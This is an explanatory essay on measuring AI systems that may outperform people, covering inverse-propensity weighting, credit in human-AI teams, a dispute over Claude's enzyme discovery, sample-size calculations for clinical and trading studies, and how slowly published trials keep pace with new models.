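If new scans are impossible, an evaluator can sometimes use differences between doctors. Suppose patients are assigned to doctors at random, and one doctor sends 50 in every 1,000 for a biopsy while another sends 30. The evaluator takes the cautious doctor's 50, removes the 20 that the system rates least suspicious, and counts the cancers among the remaining 30. If that is more than the number among the other doctor's 30, the system is better at choosing whom to test. All 50 patients had a biopsy, so no result is missing. But this tests the system only on scans that at least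 one doctor found suspicious, and a superhuman reader would differ most from doctors on scans that all of them would clear.

### Actions that nobody took

Past records can also lack any case in which someone did what the system would have done. Where such cases exist but are rare, evaluators can give them extra weight. The usual formula is the inverse-propensity estimator:

V = (1/n) · Σ [1(aᵢ = π(xᵢ)) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · Yᵢ

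For patient i, xᵢ is the patient's recorded information, aᵢ is the treatment the doctor gave, and Yᵢ is the result. π(xᵢ) is the treatment the system would have chosen, and p is the probability that doctors give treatment aᵢ to a patient with information xᵢ. The term 1(aᵢ = π(xᵢ)) equals 1 if the doctor and the system chose the same treatment and 0 otherwise. V estimates the average result if every patient had received the treatment the system chose.

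Suppose there are 1,000 similar patients and the system would give all of them drug B. Doctors gave B to 100 of them, a probability of 10%, and 70 of the 100 recovered. Each recovery counts ten times because each patient who got B stands in for ten who might have got it. The estimated recovery rate under the system's choices is therefore V = 70 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 70%.

| How often doctors choose the system's treatment | Expected matches among 1,000 patients | Weight of each match |
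|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Never | 0 | None, as 1/0 is undefined |

As p approaches zero, the weight 1/p grows without limit. When p is 0.1%, there is about a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 patients had the treatment, and the estimated recovery rate is then 0%. If one patient had it and recovered, the estimate is 100%. If two had it and both recovered, the estimate is an impossible 200%. The estimates would still average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but an evaluator has only one set of records.

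A system that is better than people will often be in the lower rows. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. An evaluator who tried to score that move from human games would have to give each example a weight of about 10,000. If people have never made a move, no weight can help, because the estimator leaves those cases out and in effect scores them as zero.

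The formula also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choice. If doctors gave drug B mainly to patients who looked strong, and didn't write that down, the 70% is too high for everyone else. Evaluators usually have to estimate p as well, and a small error in a tiny probability changes the weight a lot. They can cap the weights at, say, 20, which steadies the estimate but undervalues the unusual choices that make a superhuman system interesting. They can also fit a model that predicts results for treatments nobody tried, but those predictions are extrapolations.

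Splitting the score is more honest. The evaluator reports how often the system recommends a treatment that doctors give reasonably often, and uses past records to score the system only on those cases. The other cases need new data, which a trial can supply if doctors consider the unusual treatment safe enough to give to some patients.

### Credit inside a team

Even a perfect trial of people using a system measures the people and the system together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's "centaur evaluations" are designed to measure this combination. The lab writes the team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is human time in minutes. An evaluator would report f(0, L) for people alone, f(K, 0) for the system alone and f(K, L) for both. METR's November pilot took a similar approach, holding the task fixed and comparing how much human time each model required to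 reach the same performance.

Suppose that people alone solve 70 of 100 problems, the system alone solves 80, and the team solves 85. Adding the system to the people solves 15 more problems, and adding the people to the system solves 5 more. These gains add up to only 20 of the 85 because either could have solved most of the problems alone. The evaluator could instead average each one's gain over the two orders in which they might join, which credits the system with (80 + 15)/2 = 47.5 problems and the people with (70 + 5)/2 = 37.5, for a total of 85. This is a reasonable way to share a bonus, but neither number is the gain from adding the system or the people in either order.

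Most decisions don't require dividing the credit. An employer deciding whether to buy the system should look at the 15. An employer deciding whether staff still need to check the system's work should look at the 5. That figure can be negative if people overrule correct advice, as the Kenyan officers may have done with some red alerts.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that evaluators should concentrate on teams of people and AI, because tests of autonomous superhuman performance implicitly aim at replacing people. That is an argument about what developers should build, and an evaluator who wants to know whether a system is superhuman still needs the system's score alone, because what the human members will accept can limit a team's score. The Stanford researchers were still preparing their own evaluations, so no results yet show how large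 these differences usually are.

### The enzyme dispute

Credit is even harder to divide when people helped before the work began. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the model did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

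About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase and filed a report for people to review. Human scientists then did the laboratory work. Nobody yet knows what this biological system, which Anthropic calls ART, does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026, from The New York Times) reports that he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper describing the enzymes. He says his team noticed the repeats more than a year earlier, partly by analysing the same 2022 experiment that Claude's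 agents later retrieved. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report, Mestre says he can't prove that Anthropic took his work. He finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from and did not publish the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior specialists. Mestre is also a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers some of the enzymes, so a model might have learned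 of them without access to anybody's conversations. Neither report says that the filing describes the repeats, though.

The dispute is mostly about Y(0), what the agents would have found without any of this help. Laboratory tests can show whether ART is real and what it does, but not who should get the credit. Novelty also depends on what the system is compared with. It may be new to the published literature but familiar to specialists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many specialists already knew about Mestre's systems.

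Anthropic could learn more by repeating the search, which took less than a day. It could run the agents several times with the five examples and several times without, and use prompts written by someone who doesn't study these enzymes. It could also run a model whose training data ended before Mestre first shared his work. If that model found the repeats, his conversations with Claude could not have been necessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model is also weaker.

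## How many results it takes to tell skill from luck

A fair comparison can still give the wrong answer if it rests on too few results. Suppose two clinics each treat 100 patients, and treatment fails for one patient at the clinic with an AI system and for three at the other. Two equally good clinics would often differ by that much through luck. An evaluator can calculate beforehand how many results a study needs, but must first decide how small a difference is worth detecting.

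### Counting failures

For yes-or-no results, such as whether treatment failed, the usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the failure rate without the system and p₂ the rate with it. The square brackets hold the part that luck plays, because a yes-or-no result with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the bracket by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured gap between the groups tends to fall from the true gap.

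The 1.96 and 0.84 at the front of the formula add up to the number of standard errors wide the true gap has to be. Evaluators usually report a difference only when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because luck alone produces a gap that wide only 5% of the time. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would miss that threshold. Adding 0.84 raises the chance of passing it to 80%, the customary level of statistical power. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

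| Failure rate without the system | Failure rate with it | Cases per group | Failures expected in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% (a cut of 50%) | 2,300 | 70 |
| 2% | 1.54% (a cut of 23%) | 12,900 | 460 |
| 2% | 1.8% (a cut of 10%) | 73,000 | 2,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% (a cut of 50%) | 23,500 | 70 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% (a cut of 50%) | 235,000 | 70 |

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult was planned for the scenario in the first row. The second row gives the trial's best estimate of what the tool achieved.

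### The figure of 139,000 patients

Neither the trial's paper nor the NPR report carried by Michigan Public gives the size of the difference behind Bilal Mateen's estimate that a trial would need about 139,000 people, but it was probably a 10% cut in treatment failures. The failure rate across both groups of the trial was 2.1%, and by the formula, detecting a 10% cut from that rate takes about 69,500 patients per group, or 139,000 in all.

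The 139,000 figure could also describe a trial that measures hospitalisation and death. In discussing those outcomes, Agweyu and colleagues report simulations in which detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. About 0.33% of the trial's patients died or went to hospital, and detecting a one-quarter reduction in that rate would take about 133,000 patients.

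The failure rate without the tool was the 2% the researchers had planned for, although they blame the trial's limited precision partly on a lower failure rate than expected. The bigger problem is that a 23% cut is much smaller than a halving. If that is the tool's true effect, a trial of this size had only about a 30% chance of showing a significant difference.

That estimate allows for clustering, which the formula leaves out. The formula treats every patient as a separate piece of evidence, but the patients of one clinical officer share that officer's habits. If an officer tends to miss pneumonia, many of their patients will do badly for the same reason. Statisticians multiply the number of cases by a design effect:

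design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between officers. The Kenyan researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. Even a ρ this small raises the number of patients needed by half. If the 139,000 figure ignores clustering, the requirement would be about 209,000 patients and 2,300 officers.

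Adding patients without adding officers helps much less. If the 103 officers in the trial had seen all 139,000 patients, each would have seen about 1,350, and the design effect would have been 8.6. The sample would have been equivalent to about 16,200 independent patients. With only those officers, it could not have exceeded the equivalent of about 18,300, however many patients they saw.

### Better systems need larger studies

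The last column of the table shows why better systems take more cases to measure. Telling a system from one that fails half as often takes about 70 failures, whether the failure rate is 2% or 0.02%. Successful cases add very little information, so when failures become ten times rarer, a study needs ten times as many cases to collect the same 70.

Penda Health has 400,000 visits a year. If every visit counted, and ignoring clustering, it could tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 1% in under a week. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% would take six weeks, and telling 0.02% from 0.01% would take more than a year. Each improvement also matters less to patients than the one before. The first prevents 100 failures per 10,000 visits and the last prevents one, so a clinic might reasonably decide that the last isn't worth measuring. It is worth measuring where a failure is very serious or the system handles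 millions of cases.

### Years of profit

Trading profits also depend on both skill and luck. A strategy's Sharpe ratio, S, is its average yearly return above the risk-free rate (what a safe investment such as short-term government debt pays), divided by the standard deviation of that return, which measures how much it varies from year to year. Averaging over T years shrinks the effect of luck by a factor of √T, so the test statistic, the number of standard errors by which the average exceeds zero, is about S√T.

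| Annual Sharpe ratio | Time until the statistic averages 2 | Time for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 31 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 5.5 | 7 weeks | 3 months |

The broad American stock market has had a long-run ratio somewhat below 0.5, and investors consider a ratio of 2 over many years exceptional. A strategy would need the extraordinary ratio in the last row for seven weeks of results to distinguish it from luck. The rule also assumes that returns vary fairly regularly. A strategy that earns a little every month until it loses everything violates this assumption, and it will look excellent until the loss.

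Measuring returns more often doesn't shorten the time needed to tell skill from luck. An evaluator who switches from yearly to daily returns has about 252 times as many numbers, but the Sharpe ratio per day is smaller by a factor of √252, and the two effects cancel out. Making more independent bets does help, because it raises the annual Sharpe ratio, S, but hundreds of trades in the same few technology stocks during the same fortnight are hardly independent.

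In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) found that across 26 benchmark results, the 95% interval around an agent's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide. An agent with a measured ratio of 1 could therefore have a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3. The S√T rule gives almost exactly the same width for a one-year record.

### Contests between AI traders

Public trading contests last only weeks. In the first season of Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, six language models traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 each for 17 days from 18 October 2025. According to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, Qwen gained 22.3% and GPT-5 lost more than 62%. DeepSeek was the only other model to make money. Over 17 days, the test statistic reaches 2 only if the Sharpe ratio is above 9. Stocktwits' *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto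 Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* reported Nof1's warning that the early results "may be the result of luck".

In Nof1's next season, eight models traded American technology stocks for two weeks in four contests with different rules. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four contests, as ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reported. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results out of 28.

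The four contests seem to have covered the same two weeks, so a habit that happened to suit the market then could have paid off in all of them, and winning all four may be less convincing than it looks. Qwen, the earlier winner, wasn't among the top three this time. In a live currency-trading test at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), Qwen came first again with a gain of 9.9%, while DeepSeek, which had made money in Alpha Arena's first season, lost 15.1%.

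Luck would affect the results a lot even in a perfectly repeatable contest, because language models choose partly at random. Wang ran the same models more than once on the same stretch of the American stock market, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes those choices. Two such runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 market were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model could easily put two of them in the wrong order.

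The contests are better evidence about language models in general than about which one is best. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 trading arenas and found that the median model was profitable in only two, according to Business Standard. A typical model probably doesn't make money trading on its own under these conditions. But the arenas overlap in models and dates, so they aren't 11 independent tests.

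### The best of many

Each of those 11 arenas had at least one model that made money. But if enough strategies compete, some will do well by luck, so the winners alone don't show that AI can trade profitably everywhere. The best result reflects how many people tried more than how good the winning strategy is.

The effect is easy to calculate for independent strategies with no skill, meaning that their true Sharpe ratios are all zero.

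| Unskilled strategies tried | Average Sharpe ratio of the best one after a year | Chance that at least one passes 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | Almost certain |

The press release *Trader.ai Launches World's First AI Trading Bots Arena With 40 Live Agents* (2026) names the platform's top agent, which had gained 20.6%. To its credit, the company also published the losing agents, but it invites users to follow the top performers. Even among 40 agents with no skill, one would come out on top, and after two weeks its annualized Sharpe ratio would average about 11.

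An evaluator who knows how many strategies somebody tried can require stronger evidence. With 40 attempts, the test statistic has to pass about 3.2 instead of 1.96 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, that lengthens the track record needed from about four years to ten. This correction is too strict if the strategies resemble one another, since 40 versions of one idea amount to fewer than 40 independent attempts. It fails if nobody counted the versions the developer abandoned.

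Selection can also be hidden in the data. Wang's benchmark uses 56 large American companies. An investor who held equal amounts of all 56 in 2020 would have gained 40.1%, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Earning the difference took no skill, because the list includes only companies that are large today and leaves out those that have since shrunk.

Clinical trials that measure many things face the same risk. In the Kenyan trial, one of nine comparisons of prescribing and diagnosis was significant. Officers with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes. The researchers suggest a plausible reason, but they didn't adjust for the number of tests. Even if the tool had no effect on any of them, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result 37% of the time.

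A more reliable protection is to choose the strategy on one set of data and score it on another. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let nine frontier models develop trading strategies for the Chinese stock market with feedback from 2022 and 2023 only. Each model then had to choose one strategy, which the researchers tested on data from 2024. None of the nine beat a portfolio that held every stock equally.

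The sealed year removes the benefit of having tried many strategies, but one year is too short to show that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has any skill. The test also loses its value if developers see their score and submit again. A model that has read about 2024 in its training text may recall what happened instead of predicting it.

Beating the market isn't enough to show skill either. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a test in which researchers at Tsinghua University had ten models trade Chinese stocks from the start of 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the index and five didn't, as one might expect from coin tosses. The best gained 85.3%, against 36.9% for the index. After the researchers removed the part of each return that came from holding popular kinds of stock, only one model still had a positive return, of 0.2%, and it wasn't the one that had gained 85.3%.

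### Getting more from fewer results

Giving both systems the same cases is often the most effective way to reduce the number needed. Suppose one scan reader makes errors on 2% of scans, and a newer version corrects half of those errors and makes no new ones. To show the difference, an evaluator needs about 4,600 scans in total if the versions read separate sets, but about 780 if they read the same ones. Sharing scans reduces the number because each scan's difficulty affects both versions equally, and only the scans on which they disagree matter. The reduction is smaller if the newer version also makes new errors.

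Wang used pairs of runs to test a rule that told a trading agent to keep 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain. In all six pairs, the agent held less in stocks with the rule than without it, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. If the rule had no effect, all six pairs would agree in direction only about 3% of the time. Six pairs were enough because the effect was large and direct, but they don't show whether the rule makes money.

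Many results can't be paired because they can happen only once. The Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues paired each patient's care plan from before the AI's feedback with the one from after it. Its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, lists a planned sample of 500 patients with two notes each, far fewer than the Kenyan trial enrolled. But a patient can follow only one plan, so the study couldn't compare recoveries under the two plans.

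Where each person can get only one version, an evaluator can remove some of the luck by adjusting for measurements taken before the study. If such a measurement has a correlation of r with the final result, adjusting for it multiplies the variance by 1 − r². The developers in METR's study supplied one when they estimated how long each task would take. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of cases needed, while a correlation of 0.2, which is more typical when the result is a rare failure, reduces it by only 4%. In the Kenyan trial, adjusting for age, diagnosis and other details changed the estimate but didn't narrow the interval around it. Evaluators should list the adjustments in the plan they publish beforehand.

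Pooling several sites provides more cases and shows whether the system works in more than one place. But the system's effect may differ between sites, and then the uncertainty depends on the number of sites as well as the number of patients. Agweyu and colleagues ran a second analysis that let the tool's effect vary across the 16 clinics. The odds ratio was 0.76, compared with 0.77 in the main analysis, but the interval was wider, from 0.50 to 1.12. Sites also have to agree on what counts as a failure and run the same version of the system.

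For trading, the equivalent is to add past years, but the model may remember them. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. An agent built on that model could look skilled in 2022 by recalling what happened. Wang's benchmark therefore hides names and dates in some runs, which makes the memories harder to use but may not remove them.

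An evaluator can also choose results that happen more often. If a clinic can identify patients whose treatment fails 20% of the time, it takes only about 200 patients per group to tell a 20% failure rate from a 10% one, but the study then provides little evidence about other patients. In the Kenyan trial, 2,000 rated notes were enough for a clear answer and more than 9,000 patients were not, because every note got a rating and almost no patients had a treatment failure. Ratings need a smaller sample partly because they are expert judgments, so an evaluator who switches to them is again relying on what measuring results was meant to replace.

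Wang's benchmark gets more results from a trading agent, without relying on opinion, by scoring each decision rather than only the final return. It compares each decision with the same decision about a random stock from the same sector on the same day. An agent that decides every five trading days makes dozens of scored decisions in a year. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill, but Wang concludes that the agents did no better than chance.

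The last way to save cases is to stop early when the answer is already clear. An evaluator who checks the results five times during a study and stops as soon as the statistic passes 1.96 will find a difference where none exists about 14% of the time instead of 5%. One common sequential test corrects for this by requiring the statistic to pass about 2.41 at each of the five checks. If the effect is large, the study ends much sooner. If it is small, the study runs to the end and needs about 23% more cases than one with a single final check. Studies that stop early also tend to exaggerate the effect, because luck was probably inflating the result when they stopped.

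The Kenyan researchers didn't plan a rule for stopping early if the benefit was clear, although an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients. The delay in getting results would have limited how much such a rule could reduce enrollment. They enrolled about 110 patients a day and waited 14 days for each result, so at any check about 1,600 patients would have been in the study without a result yet.

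## Results that arrive after the model has been replaced

The Kenyan researchers waited 14 days for each patient's result, but their paper appeared almost a year after the last patient enrolled. By then OpenAI had released several models more capable than GPT-4o, which the trial tested. The trial still measured what happened when clinical officers used that tool, but its results are a less certain guide for a clinic choosing a tool today.

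### How long a model stays on top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into one index of how capable a language model is. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

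The table compares the wait for different results with that pace, assuming it continues.

| Result | Usual wait | Changes of leader during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Whether code passes its tests | Minutes | None |
| Whether a weather forecast was right | Up to two weeks | Usually none |
| Whether treatment failed, as the Kenyan trial defined it | 14 days | Usually none |
| Whether a woman with a clear mammogram develops an interval cancer | Up to two years | About 15 |
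| Whether a regulator approves a drug that the system proposed | Often ten years or more | 75 or more |

A model doesn't become useless when another takes first place. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, or about two points in seven weeks. The uncertainty in a single model's score is often larger than that two-point gain. Clinics and companies also don't switch models every time the lead changes, so a result can matter to them for years after the model has lost first place.

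### Where the Kenyan trial's two years went

GPT-4o had been out for about two years when *Nature Medicine* accepted the trial's paper, which the journal published that summer. The dates Agweyu and colleagues give, together with the model's release date, show what caused the delay.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4o's release to the first patient | 13 May 2024 to 22 April 2025 | 344 |
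| Enrolling patients | 22 April to 16 July 2025 | 85 |
| Waiting for the last patient's result | 16 to 30 July 2025 | 14 |
| Analysing the data and writing the paper | 30 July to 16 December 2025 | 139 |
| Peer review and revision | 16 December 2025 to 2 June 2026 | 168 |

Waiting for the last result took 2% of the 750 days, while writing and reviewing the paper took 41%. Researchers can avoid some of that delay by posting a paper publicly when they submit it, but readers then see it before reviewers have checked it.

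Almost half of the time passed before the trial began. The exact share is uncertain because the paper says the tool used the "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o, which can't be right because patients were already enrolling in April. This may be a misprint for May 2024. If Penda instead used OpenAI's November 2024 release, the model was only five months old when the first patient arrived.

In either case, stronger models already existed. Epoch AI's index gives the November version of GPT-4o a score of 129. OpenAI's o3, released six days before enrollment began, scores 147, and the leading model when the journal accepted the paper scores 161. GPT-4o was therefore 18 points behind when the trial began and 32 points behind at acceptance. Faster publication could have reduced only the 14 points added in between. Penda may have had good reasons not to use a stronger model, since its tool had to answer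 within seconds and cost a few cents per patient.

In the Swedish mammography trial, by contrast, much of the delay was the time the outcome took to appear. The last women joined in December 2022, and the researchers then had to wait about two years to count interval cancers.

Larger trials take longer, so their results are more precise but concern an older model. At the Kenyan trial's pace of about 110 patients a day, enrolling the 139,000 that Bilal Mateen thought necessary would have taken about three and a half years, and GPT-4o would have been more than four years old by the end. Agweyu and colleagues say they and others involved considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and practical difficulties. They call their findings a "temporal benchmark", meaning that the results apply to the model of that time and aren't a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

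### Slow trials or old models

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the same delay across 11,628 papers. For each paper that named a model, they counted the time from the release of the newest model named to the paper's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

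Some of this growth was inevitable, because a model gets a month older every month once its developer stops updating it. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months. They moved to newer models, but only fast enough to offset a little over half of the ageing.

Randomised trials tested much older models than most other studies did. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints (papers posted before peer review). Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this gap comes mainly from which models researchers choose, not how long trials take. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still being updated, trials lagged no further behind than other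 studies.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of a trial's length from the effect of its choice of model very well. A trial that started in early 2023 with GPT-3.5 used a current model, but if its paper came out in 2025, the trial would count as having tested a discontinued family. The trial's length would then be mistaken for a bad choice of model. The comparison also seems to date an active family by a recent release, which would make a trial that used an early version look more current than it was. Only 22 trials tested an active family, which Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge is too few to rule out an effect of trial length. The Kenyan calendar suggests that both causes matter.

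Only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version they tested, such as a version number or the date of access. Without this detail, other researchers can't tell how old the model was or repeat the test. Researchers could fix this immediately by reporting the version in every trial.

### The Frontier Lag audit

A model's age is a rough guide to its ability, because companies often release a strong model and a cheap one on the same day. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) therefore used Epoch AI's index to measure the gap between models. They searched a database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to pick out 18,574 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They then compared the highest-scoring model in each paper with the best model available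 at the time of the test.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers where it could be calculated. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, that is about nine months of progress. The gap also widened by 4.07 points a year. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year, while the models in papers improved by roughly eight, about two-thirds as fast.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18% of the papers available to the audit in full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication.

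| Assumption about the test date | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication (the main analysis) | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers that state a date and have a scored model | 3.52 |

The last two figures are close, which may mean papers typically appear about a year after the test rather than six months. In that case, researchers mostly tested models about three months behind, and most of the delay came after testing. But researchers who state their dates may also be more careful in other ways, including their choice of model, so the true median for all papers could be higher than 3.52.

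Other uncertainties are smaller. Many papers identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as GPT-3.5. When they instead guessed the version from the paper's date, the median gap fell to 9.01. They estimate that they found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked.

The gap also doesn't measure how often papers are wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models. If old models were the main reason for disappointing results, we might expect papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did. Their audit found no reliable difference between the two groups.

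A paper becomes misleading when it claims more than it tested. A finding that GPT-4o mini failed to read heart traces without tools stays true however good later models become, but a claim that "AI" can't read them may already be false when the paper appears. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the papers' abstracts made the broader kind of claim, and the practice became more common each year.

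### What an outdated result still shows

In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, the physician Vinay Prasad argues that a comparison of medical AI tools published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 was already obsolete. The researchers had last tested the tools in February. He also calls academic medicine too slow to study such products. He thinks speed and access to patients' records will decide which tools doctors use, and that accuracy matters least.

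His criticism is strongest for the question that drew attention to the paper, which tool was best. At the recent pace, the leading tool could change twice in four months. But a doctor who still uses one of the tested versions can learn something from its score, and studies can also answer questions that aren't about rankings.

In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, computer scientist Ehud Reiter agrees with Prasad about rankings. He sees no reason to care whether an obsolete version of GPT beats an obsolete version of Gemini. But he finds failures shared by every model in a study very interesting, because they may come from the technology in general or from how people use it.

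Reiter's example is a study in which members of the public role-played medical scenarios and tried to work out what was wrong. People using GPT-4o identified a relevant condition 42% to 54% of the time, and people using either of two other AI models did somewhat worse. A comparison group, who could use whatever they liked, such as a search engine, succeeded 55% to 67% of the time. All three models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenario directly, so they had enough medical knowledge, but it didn't come out in conversation with ordinary people. A newer model with more medical knowledge might have the same problem. Reiter accepts that newer models may do better, but he wants solid experimental data before anyone claims it.

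An old trial can also show how a workflow performs. In Kenya, officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that the expert panel reviewed. That result depends on the officers' workload, training and trust as well as on the model. A better model would probably not persuade officers who click past every alert, so Penda can use the finding to redesign its alerts whichever model it installs next.

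Finally, if a tool based on an old model clearly reduces deaths, the same tool with a better model should reduce them at least as much, provided the newer model is no worse at that particular task. A higher score on a general index doesn't guarantee this. The newer version of the mammography system, for example, was no better at flagging interval cancers.

If an old model helped, that may suggest a newer one will help at least as much, but if the old model failed, a newer one might still succeed. Evidence of safety also carries over poorly, because a more capable model can make different mistakes, and clinicians who trust it more may catch fewer of them. For a clinic deciding whether to upgrade, the old trial is therefore better evidence that the tool can help than that the new version is safe.

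### Trials that change models midway

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that a trial could name the newest model when it registers and then adapt, or treat the model as a replaceable part. In Kenya, for example, Penda could have moved the officers who had the tool from GPT-4o to a newer model halfway through enrollment. The trial would then have measured the effect of giving officers an assistant that Penda keeps up to date, which is closer to what a clinic buys.

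The researchers would still have to compare each version with unaided officers during the same weeks. If they compared the old version's patients in May to the new version's patients in July, a change in the weather or a flu outbreak could look like an effect of the upgrade.

Splitting the results by version makes the estimates less precise. If each version had covered half of the Kenyan trial's patients and had the same estimated effect, the interval around each version's odds ratio would have run from about 0.48 to 1.24, compared with 0.55 to 1.08 for the whole trial. The estimated difference between the versions would have a standard error twice that of the tool's overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect would take about four times as many patients.

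Such a trial can therefore estimate the average effect of the versions it used, but it will seldom show which version was better. If we apply that average to the next upgrade, we assume that future versions will resemble past ones. If an upgrade changes what the tool can do, for example by letting it order tests itself, that assumption fails and the clinic needs a new trial.

The researchers should also decide in advance what would justify changing models. Otherwise they might replace a version because of poor early results that were due to bad luck, and the next version would probably look better even if it were identical. A reasonable rule would be to switch on fixed dates, provided the new model first passes a safety test on old notes. Officers also need time to learn how far to trust a new version, so its first weeks may understate its long-run effect.

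### Forecasting tests that keep adding questions

Forecasting lets evaluators test new models continuously. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, regularly gives AI systems new questions about events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds tournaments in which automated forecasters compete on such questions. A model can't have read the answers during training, and evaluators can enter a new model in the next round instead of designing a new study.

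The questions that resolve soonest dominate the early scores. For some questions, ForecastBench asks for forecasts at eight horizons, from 7 days to ten years. Only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts resolve within seven weeks, so a model's ranking while it leads Epoch AI's index doesn't directly measure its forecasts a year ahead. Evaluators who use the ranking for long-range work have to assume that short-range skill carries over. A model can do well over 30 days by assuming that little will change, but that assumption works much less well over ten years.

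Scoring questions as soon as they settle can also create a bias. Suppose evaluators ask 100 questions, each about whether some event will happen within a year, and 40 of the events will happen, spread evenly through the year. After seven weeks, about five questions have settled, all as yes, because nobody can be sure of a no until the year ends. A forecaster that gave every event a 95% chance would score very well on those five. To prevent this, evaluators should score a question only after its deadline, even if the answer is already known.

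ForecastBench's original design avoided some of the wait for results by scoring unsettled market questions against the current market price. But this measures agreement with other forecasters, so a superhuman forecaster would lose points whenever it was right and the price hadn't yet moved to match its forecast.

Different rounds also contain different questions, so a model may score better in June than another did in March because the June questions were easier. Evaluators can adjust for this by having one unchanged model answer both sets, as long as its developer keeps it available.

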